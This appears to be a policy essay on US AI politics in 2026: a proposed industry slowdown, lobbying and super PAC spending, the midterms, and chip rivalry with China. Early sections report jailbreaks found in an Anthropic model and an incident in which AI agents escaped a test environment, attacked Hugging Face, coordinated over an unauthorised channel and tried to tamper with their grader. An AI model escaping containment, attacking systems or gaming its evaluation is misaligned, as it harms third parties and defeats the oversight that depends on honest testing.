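Apart from Cairncross, the cyber director who helped lead the response to Mythos, it is hard to say which officials the model alarmed. The evidence about Bessent is indirect. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) mentions a late-April Wall Street Journal profile of him, which described a standing effort in the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. The timing is consistent with Mythos having alarmed him, as is the Treasury's responsibility for helping to protect the financial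 system from cyberattacks. But an effort this broad could have begun for other reasons.

The June export restriction on Fable and Mythos is a clearer case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday. That Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told someone in the administration that Amazon had found jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. By Friday evening the Commerce Department had imposed the restriction in a private letter, and Fable was offline. *ChinaTalk* joked that the administration, which had mocked Biden's officials for regulatory overreach, had now become worried about AI safety itself.

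Demonstrations worked where years of argument had not because an official who sees a model find a way into a computer system does not need an opinion about superintelligence to see the danger, and some agency already has the job of preventing break-ins. Acting was also politically easy. The restriction hurt one company for a couple of weeks, needed no vote in Congress, and kept an American technology away from foreigners. Officials could impose it without believing the third premise.

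Officials can also respond to bad demonstrations. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and that it found only weaknesses older models could easily identify. Officials phoned Amodei and later complained that he had explained why he saw no need to shut the model down instead of taking the problem more seriously.

### The call for a slowdown

In July, staff of several AI companies published the statement asking Washington to help them pace AI progress. Its signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published an essay saying the slowdown should start now.

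He gave two reasons. The first was that recursive self-improvement had begun and could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. The second was an accident at OpenAI in July. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment during a hacking exam. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

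Nobody was hurt and the losses were small. Amodei worries that a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders checking that they had, but he explicitly did not ask for a halt in training. He thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

In the first of the plan's three steps, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, including a badge and a company laptop, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). The evaluators could publish their findings, but the company could black out sensitive passages. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

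Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They might, for example, cap the computing power they use in training or restrict the use of AI to improve AI. They might need the antitrust exemption to do this, because US law treats an agreement between competitors that does nothing but restrict output as illegal whatever its motive, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a joint slowdown that way. A court would probably be more lenient toward companies that paid for safety research together while each set its own schedule. Amodei suggested in a footnote that the government could mediate between the companies or waive the antitrust rules.

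The last step is to seek agreements with China that each side could verify. Amodei was doubtful about how far this could go. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wanted the United States in the meantime to deny China advanced chips, act against smuggling, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. American companies could then slow down by as much as their lead allowed.

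The size of that lead is a problem for the plan, because the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Either chip controls would have to widen the lead substantially, or China would have to slow down too. Beijing was unlikely to welcome a proposal to do both at once. China's foreign ministry rejected attempts to curb the country's technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, and the state-backed Global Times called the approach a "Cold War" mentality.

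### Who agreed, and with what

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support over the weekend. The agreement was striking because these companies compete fiercely.

It was also rather thin. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Nadella backed independent auditors, but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster.

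Trump first replied on Sunday, while he was in Ireland. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that the dangers they described would not come about, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Yet over the same weekend he accepted that AI needed some kind of regulation, according to Exame's *Trump diz que proteção para IA é presidente ‘forte e inteligente’* (2026).

By Monday Trump's position had hardened. He wrote on Truth Social that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Trump told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

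### Sacks's objections

David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that their two companies were the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was growing, so they didn't need anyone's permission. If they refused to slow down until they got the rules they wanted, he wrote, it would look like blackmail.

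This is a good challenge, and Altman partly conceded it by saying that OpenAI could begin at once. OpenAI had already paused training on its newest model for a little over two weeks. But Sacks also said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it". Holland & Knight warns that such an agreement between the two leading competitors could be illegal. Each company could lawfully slow down alone, but it would then have to trust the other to do the same.

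Sacks also doubted the motive. He argued that giving up some power for reliability is good business, because a company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. He is probably right that these incentives exist, but they are weakest for the worst accidents, since a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and a lawsuit comes after the damage.

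His last main charge was regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, and to evaluators with ties to Anthropic policing its weaker competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

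Those ties are a fair reason to want different evaluators, or public ones, but they do not show that outside evaluation is a bad idea. The charge about smaller competitors is weaker, at least against the law Amodei proposed in June, because that law would require testing only above a threshold of computing power. In August Sacks had made a more general case against any AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that models would wait for approval while China accepted no such constraints.

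Trump and Sacks seem to have disagreed about what the rules would do, though either belief is enough to reject the plan. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, while Sacks thought the same leaders wanted regulation because it would protect them.

People who favour regulation also had doubts about Amodei. Karpf agreed that an unrestrained race would lead to the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Senators had sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Other lawmakers worried that such a waiver would strengthen the biggest companies (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

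### Why Bessent and not Trump?

Bessent took AI risk seriously enough to put testing and a warning line on the agenda with China, while Trump called a warning about AI a hoax. They may have differed for several reasons.

Trump had cause to dislike the messenger, Anthropic's Amodei. Anthropic had demanded limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The June shutdown also suggests that the source matters, since officials acted on a call from Amazon and dismissed Amodei's reassurances. But the administration's distrust had limits. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, and officials believed what Mythos could do even though it was an Anthropic product. Trump also did not change his mind when Musk and Altman agreed with Amodei.

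The essay's timing was as bad as the data-centre cap's, with the midterm elections seven weeks away. Trump treated the warnings and the data-centre protests as a single conspiracy. He sounded milder after the elections, but the moderate rules he spoke of in Shenzhen were not a slowdown.

Trump repeatedly gave beating China as his reason. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Amodei also wanted to beat China and made the American lead a condition of slowing down. He was stricter on chip sales than Trump, who was open to letting China buy Nvidia's H200. Still, "slow down" is hard to reconcile with "win", and few people read the conditions in a 3,800-word essay.

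The **size of the request** explains more than the others. Nobody asked Bessent to slow the industry down. He took up monitoring, talks and a warning line, which cost little. When Trump considered measures of that size, he accepted them too:

| What Amodei asked for in September | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised; the White House Accord supports similar steps |
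| A joint slowdown, with an antitrust waiver | Neither agreed; lawmakers are divided over the waiver |
| Tighter chip controls | Commerce acted against Megaspeed |
| Verifiable agreements with China | A dialogue and an incident channel, with no limits to verify |

By the end of September, the president, who had called the warnings a hoax, had agreed with Xi to set up the incident channel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed it in a footnote and turned to legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. The essay may not have caused any of this, because the talks with China were already under way. But the pattern fits the first two premises, which imply that mildly worried officials will take precautions that require little of them.

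The evidence for the fourth premise is weaker. In the spring and in June, officials responded to what models could do, but in September the president brushed aside one of the most explicit warnings an AI chief executive had ever given. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Trump apparently did not see the attack by hundreds of agents on another company as such a moment.

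Supporters of plain warnings could reply that September was a poor test, since Amodei led with damage to the internet rather than extinction. They could also say that years of warnings had taught officials how to interpret Mythos when it arrived. Both replies are reasonable, but the second is very hard to check because every official who saw Mythos had already lived through those years of argument.

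### What people who brief politicians report

The evidence from ControlAI, whose staff tell legislators directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, is more encouraging. By its own count, it had briefed more than 70 British legislators by May 2025, and by that December more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. At the least, this suggests that hearing about extinction doesn't always stop politicians from publicly backing a proposal.

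It is much weaker evidence about the White House. Legislators who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who decline, and ControlAI did not give a comparable group a softer briefing to see how many would sign. A British backbencher also gives up very little by signing. Britain has no lead over China to lose, and a member of Parliament who supports binding rules does not have to write or enforce them.

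In April 2026, Kelly and colleagues spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing talking directly about loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and people from industry. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, and the dialogue announced in May seemed to support their view. But people who attend a conference on cooperation tend to favour it, and visitors who come to make a case may mistake politeness for agreement.

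American politicians have begun to hear similar briefings. In the week after Amodei's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to one with outside experts, and House Democrats met privately to discuss AI. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, called for a full pause on self-improving AI. Republican leaders were more cautious, though House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to meet the industry and agree on safeguards. The warnings moved some people in Washington, but mostly Democrats, whose party did not hold the White House.

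## The case that organised interests decide, whatever the message

The profit pitch and the plain warning both rely on officials trying to adopt proposals that convince them. On a more sceptical view, officials hear many convincing proposals and adopt the ones with strong backers and weak opponents. A cap on data centres would then fail however its advocates presented it, because the companies that would lose money are organised and most of the people it would protect are not.

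### Why a few losers can beat many winners

The economist Mancur Olson explained the imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a cap would cost five companies $20 billion each and would be worth $600 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $204 billion and the companies would lose $100 billion, so the cap would be a good policy.

Now suppose that a lobbying campaign can move the chance of adoption by one percentage point. That point is worth $200 million to one company, so it will pay for a large campaign even if the other four contribute nothing. A point in the other direction is worth about $2 billion to the public as a whole, but that is only $6 per person, and people get it whether or not they helped. Most people will therefore reasonably decide not to campaign.

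Olson's argument allows for exceptions, and two of them have happened with AI. People organise when a burden falls on them in particular, as when a developer plans a data centre near their homes. A rich donor can pay for a whole campaign alone.

### What lobbyists do for officials

Hall and Deardorff (2006) point out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that the evidence fits badly with the popular view that lobbyists buy votes or change officials' minds. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and typical campaign contributions are tiny. In one study they discuss, farm groups secured votes on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 each, an implausibly low price for a vote in Congress.

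"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbying subsidises a legislator's work. Influencing policy takes effort, and legislators have little time, few staff and many issues they care about. When a lobbyist provides research, political intelligence and labour on one of those issues, the legislator does more on it without having changed their mind.

The theory is about Congress, but it plausibly applies to any official with too few staff for their responsibilities. Bessent's Treasury team is small for the AI dialogue it has to run. Companies can give far more of this help than advocates can. Six of them (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while the Coalition for a Baruch Plan has one full-time director.

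However, a subsidy works only if the recipient is willing. If no official wants a halt to superintelligence, none will use even a perfect draft treaty. So under this theory, a message can still matter early on, when an official is deciding what to care about.

### How often policy changes

Between 1999 and 2002, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists to name the last issue they had worked on, so that their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) would not cover only famous lobbying fights. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

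At the end, policy had not changed on 58 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. Advocates also rarely managed to change the terms in which Washington discussed an issue, which gives less reason to hope that better framing will rescue a proposal.

Money did little to predict which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the issues where the comparison was possible, and the side that gave more to campaigns did so on 47%. One reason is that rich groups usually faced other rich groups. One side had a very large advantage in money on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy with that advantage held off change on six issues out of seven, while challengers with it won change on only five out of twelve. These small numbers suggest that money helps more with blocking change than with winning it. Existing policy may also already favour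 whoever won earlier fights.

American AI companies may currently build as much computing capacity as they can pay for and get permits for, and opponents of a cap only have to keep it that way. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current Congress. A company that dislikes a bill can usually wait for it to die.

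The White House mattered much more than money. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was. Challengers had a 24% chance of winning some change, which fell to 6% if the administration opposed them.

Organised opposition largely prevented a policy change in one of their cases but not in another. In the first, American farmers wanted to sell food to Cuba, but Cuban Americans in Florida, a state that decided presidential elections, opposed it. Presidents of both parties left the embargo largely in place. In the other, drug companies fought a proposal to let manufacturers make cheap copies of AIDS drugs for Africa without paying for a licence. The companies had more resources than their opponents, and Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill,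 but President Clinton then adopted it by executive order.

Clinton's order counts against the claim that organised interests always decide. A possible reply comes from Yackee (2010), who asked in a review of the book whether officials' support is a resource that lobbyists use or the thing they are trying to obtain. If companies had first lobbied a president onto their side, the model would attribute their success to the president's support. Yackee also asked whether change on 40% of issues within four years should count as a bias towards the status quo, though four years is a long time for an advocate who thinks superintelligence may be close.

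### Lobbying inside the president's own offices

Some of the best evidence on the executive branch comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews important regulations for the president before agencies issue them. Anyone may ask OMB for a meeting. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined 1,515 rules from 2005 to 2011. For the 119 rules on which outside groups had lobbied OMB, they used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the text changed during the review.

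Half of the lobbied rules changed by 11% or more. Each additional meeting that only industry attended was associated with another 2.3 percentage points of change. Meetings that only public interest groups attended had no statistically significant effect.

The estimates don't show that OMB listens only to companies. A meeting with public interest groups had an estimated effect of about 5 points, twice that of a meeting with industry, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, probably because such meetings were rare. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, found that 65% of the people at OMB's meetings represented industry and 12% represented public interest groups. These findings are better evidence that companies attend more often than that they are more persuasive when they do.

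Groups may also lobby on rules that they already expect OMB to change, and the changes could have gone against them. Still, the pattern matters for a data-centre cap, which would need detailed rules on what counts as a data centre, who gets the remaining capacity and how to treat half-built sites. Companies that failed to stop the cap would have a second chance to influence it when they met with OMB about those rules.

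### Who would fight a warning line, and who would fight a cap?

| Group | Under an incident channel | Under a cap on new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Little change; calmer relations might help sales to China | Lose orders for new sites; efficient chips become more valuable |
| Cloud firms | May hear of attacks earlier | Lose planned growth; existing sites earn higher rents |
| Leading labs | Washington may tell Beijing about their failures | Get less computing for new models; rivals cannot easily outbuild them |
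| Later entrants | Same exposure as the leaders, with fewer lawyers | May find no affordable computing to rent |
| Investors | Slightly lower risk of a disaster | Lose on companies that need growth; gain on owners of existing capacity |
| Unions | Little change | Building trades lose work; workers whom AI might replace gain time |
| Communities near planned sites | Little change | Avoid noise and strain on the grid; lose tax revenue and building jobs |

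Almost nobody has a reason to oppose the incident channel. The leading labs have the most at stake, because a warning to Beijing about an American failure could leak and lead to lawsuits. But trying to block the channel would hardly be worth the bad publicity, so they would probably lobby over which incidents count and how much detail the government passes on. Nobody has a strong commercial reason to campaign for the channel either, so it depends on an official who wants one.

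The cap has obvious opponents, but it could benefit firms that already own computing capacity. Suppose a cloud firm has 10 units and plans to build 5 more. Each unit earns 1 over its lifetime, and each new one costs 0.6 to build. Without the cap, the firm earns 15 and spends 3 on construction, which leaves 12. With the cap, it keeps its 10 units and computing becomes scarcer. If rental prices rise by 20%, the firm still ends up with 12, and if they rise by more, it is better off with the cap. A newcomer that owns nothing and planned to build 5 units loses its expected profit of 2.

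Whether the cloud industry opposes a cap depends partly on how negotiators write it. If current owners keep the capacity they have, some of them might quietly come to favour it. They would have much less to gain if the United States and China had to end up with equal totals, or if the government auctioned the permitted capacity. Leading labs that rent their computing would be worse off than those that own it. Chip makers would find it hardest to accept any version, because they could sell even a better chip only to buyers with room for it under the cap.

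Trump's choices so far fit this view, since he has accepted the proposal that costs companies little and has not accepted a cap. But a cap would also threaten the American lead, so a president who cared only about China would have made the same choices. Human control of military decisions is a slightly better test of the two explanations, because it limits what the armed forces may do but costs AI companies almost nothing. Both leaders endorsed it, which is more consistent with industry's costs mattering than with rivalry ruling out every restraint, though a spoken promise this vague may not restrain much.

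### What the industry spent in 2026

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and spending kept rising. POGO, a watchdog group, calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings total only $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

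Nvidia's lobbying spending grew fastest, from $640,000 in all of 2024 to just over $6 million in the first nine months of 2026. That is still very little for a company worth trillions, and far less than a cap could cost it. Either influence is very cheap or, as Hall and Deardorff would expect, the money mostly pays for people to help officials who already agree with Nvidia.

Some of this lobbying targets the executive branch directly. Anthropic's lobbyists met White House and Commerce Department officials in the spring, when their main subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied the White House and several departments on subjects that included antitrust protection for competitors who share information. Infobae does not list an agreement with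 China among either company's lobbying subjects.

Election spending was much larger and went to both sides. Most of it came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
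| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a narrower count of $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

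Of these two networks, the one that wants stronger rules spent more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is clearly wrong about them but closer to the truth about the biggest donors. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and NDTV Profit notes that technology billionaires have also spent vast sums courting Trump. Those donors want many things from a president besides AI policy, so it is hard to say how much of their money relates to an agreement with China.

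Leading the Future's record is less impressive given the races it chose. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Backing a candidate who is going to win anyway doesn't show power over voters. It may still secure a friendly hearing afterwards, which lobbyists need in Hall and Deardorff's account.

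Even the most expensive fight is hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Bores lost, even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had made an example of Bores without getting an ally elected. Its campaign also angered OpenAI's staff, and Brockman cancelled a further donation of $25 million.

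### From Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders

The groups that want to restrain AI companies have less in common than the companies do. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has proposed a law that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Others who want restraint include labour activists, religious conservatives, parents worried about chatbots, people who live near data centres and researchers who fear extinction.

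Some of the campaign groups are deliberately bipartisan. Public First has one Democratic and one Republican leader, both former members of Congress. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that wants regulation, spent more than $1 million campaigning against a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

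A coalition like this can block proposals because its members can all oppose a federal law that overrides state rules without agreeing on what should replace those rules. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in their sample, where defenders of existing policy almost always formed a single side, while challengers sometimes fought one another.

People who distrust AI companies would find it harder to unite behind an agreement with China, because they would have to want the same thing. Steve Bannon has been one of the loudest China hawks in American politics for years. He could support a ban on superintelligence at home and still reject a treaty that relied on China to keep its promises or let Chinese inspectors into the United States. Bernie Sanders's supporters might accept the treaty but object if it protected the profits of existing data centre owners. Advocates who count everyone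 who distrusts AI companies as a supporter of coordination will overestimate their support.

### What the midterms showed

By election day the public had become quite hostile to AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. In another exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which does not name the pollster. The 56% figure may be too high, because people often overstate how much an issue affected their vote when a pollster asks about it.

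Local votes are stronger evidence because voters were deciding only about data centres. According to Stan, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures tend to appear where opposition is already strong, but that alone is unlikely to explain so lopsided a result.

The evidence from candidate races is less clear. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Democrats in Texas and Ohio also campaigned against data centres and beat Republican incumbents. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) acknowledges that Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so the issue may have added a little support in races they would have won anyway.

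None of this shows whether voters want a deal with Beijing. Someone who thinks AI is harmful could support a joint limit, a limit on American companies alone, or a race to ensure that the technology is at least American. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where her party needed it to. That suggests beating China is a weak argument for building a data centre in someone's town, but it is only a hint about how residents would judge a treaty.

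The results may still change what the industry wants. If towns keep turning down data centres, American companies will face a limit that their Chinese competitors do not. A joint cap would then look better to the American companies, since it would restrict their rivals too. But Beijing would have less reason to make concessions for a cap if American voters were already slowing construction without one.

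Voters also cannot easily turn their mood into policy. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Trump could veto whatever passed. He cannot run again, so voters' main way to pressure him is through Republicans who can. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. He could well be right about Congress, but the president could still do nothing.

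### Baptists, bootleggers and AI labs

Companies sometimes lobby for regulation. Yandle, an economist who had worked in government, gave the best-known explanation in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported limits on alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same limits because closing the legal shops brought them customers. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the limits. In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2025), Yandle says he came to think that industry and labour often want regulators to protect them from competition and new technology.

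Many of the labs' requests fit their commercial interests. Tighter export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. An antitrust exemption would let the leading companies coordinate. Complying with testing rules costs a rich company a smaller share of its revenue than a poor one. If Anthropic cared only about profit, it might well have asked for all three.

A lab that cared only about safety might also have asked for all three, so the requests alone cannot show whether safety or profit motivates it. How a lab acts when the two conflict would be better evidence, but that record is mixed. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, which could cost Anthropic a great deal, and the company has spent heavily on elections for a cause that the US president dislikes. But in September he did not ask for a halt in training, which would bring safety and profit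 into the sharpest conflict. OpenAI is even harder to classify, because its chief executive endorsed pacing while its president was a leading donor to the network that wants light rules.

For an advocate, an ally's motive may matter less than the text of the proposal. A "bootlegger", who supports a rule for profit, is a useful ally until the details are negotiated, and tends to know those details better than the "Baptist", who supports it on principle. If cloud firms supported a cap, for example, they would want existing owners to keep their capacity and would prefer light inspection. Advocates would have to decide how much of that they could accept before the cap stopped protecting anyone.

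The theory also gives the message a bigger role than this section's sceptics do, because the bootleggers need a Baptist whom officials will listen to. The working paper *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applies Yandle's idea to its author's years in government and finds that which moral arguments succeed varies dramatically from one administration to the next. So the right framing might still decide which of two well-funded coalitions wins.

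### But the industry is divided, and it sometimes loses

The AI industry cannot agree on what it wants, which is hard to explain if organised interests decide everything. Its two networks spent more than $20 million fighting each other over one congressional seat. The government has also moved against companies in the industry, taking Anthropic's Fable offline in a weekend and acting against Megaspeed although the case embarrassed Nvidia. Some politicians who benefit from the industry's money still make their own decisions. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

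Sceptics can reply that the industry is divided over fairly small questions. Leading the Future and Public First disagree about testing, transparency and state laws, but both promote AI, and neither made a cap with China its cause. A company can also lose an argument about one model or one customer without putting its growth at risk. Division also does little damage to a side that only wants to stop a bill, because the bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and opponents can block it at any of those stages.

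This reply works well for any proposal that needs Congress. It works less well for what a president can do alone. Baumgartner and colleagues found the administration's position very important there, and Clinton overrode a richer industry with a signature. If sceptics respond that some interest must have been behind the president, no outcome could count against their view. They would do better to make predictions in advance, for instance that cloud firms will fight a cap much harder if it takes capacity away from existing owners than if it lets them keep it.

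## The case that rivalry with China limits any deal

A president who had satisfied every American company would still need an agreement that Beijing would sign and keep. Chris McGuire doubts that one is available yet. He led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, gives four reasons:

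1. Beijing treats talks on AI safety as a route to American chips. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls.
2. China believes it can catch up, so it will not accept limits that would leave it in second place.
3. Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and think that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.
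4. China's leaders have never had a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, which McGuire credits with making American and Soviet negotiators serious.

McGuire concludes that Washington should widen its lead first. It should talk to Beijing about safety, keep chips off the agenda, and apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American computing power. He argues that once China was far behind and afraid of American AI, it would want limits on American systems badly enough to accept limits of its own. He rejects both loosening the controls and waiting, because they bet on Beijing's goodwill or on a disaster big enough to change its mind.

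### How long would a bigger lead take?

In May 2026 McGuire estimated that the US led China in AI by eight months, and he thought much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. He wrote that AI models were doubling in capability every four months. Taken literally, that rate would make American models 4 times as capable as Chinese ones with an eight-month lead and 64 times as capable with a 24-month lead, which explains why he calls the longer lead an eternity.

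But the American lead can grow by at most one month per month, and only if Chinese progress stops completely. Going from 8 months to 18 would then take ten months. If China kept advancing at half the American speed, reaching 18 months would take 20 months and reaching 24 would take 32. A campaign that began in January 2027 would then reach the upper target of 24 months in September 2029, after Trump has left office. That would be too late if, as Amodei fears, a disaster comes within a year.

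The journalist Sebastian Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but now thinks they have failed. He told The Wire China in May that China was only six months behind. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* also argues that the controls pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently and are only delaying the day China catches up.

In a debate with Mallaby on a CFR podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire replied that the controls get harsher as frontier models need more chips. He estimated that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce about 4% of Nvidia's AI computing power that year, even on generous assumptions. Nvidia's best chip was about five times better than Huawei's, and Huawei's own plans implied that it would be 17 times better within two years. These are good reasons to expect the gap in chips to grow,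 but McGuire acknowledged that Chinese labs can make up some of the difference by training on the outputs of American models.

### Does Beijing still want the chips?

The claim that Beijing joins safety talks to get chips looked stronger in May than it does now. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written just after the Beijing summit, called chip sales the most practical test of each side's sincerity in the AI talks.

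In September, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that security-related export controls had been "off the table" in that week's trade talks. China's foreign ministry listed eight results of the Washington summit, including the AI dialogue, and did not mention export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this strange because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. Chan thinks Beijing has become more confident in its own chips.

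Beijing had also passed up chips that Washington was willing to sell. The Fudan researchers explain that American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering. They write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

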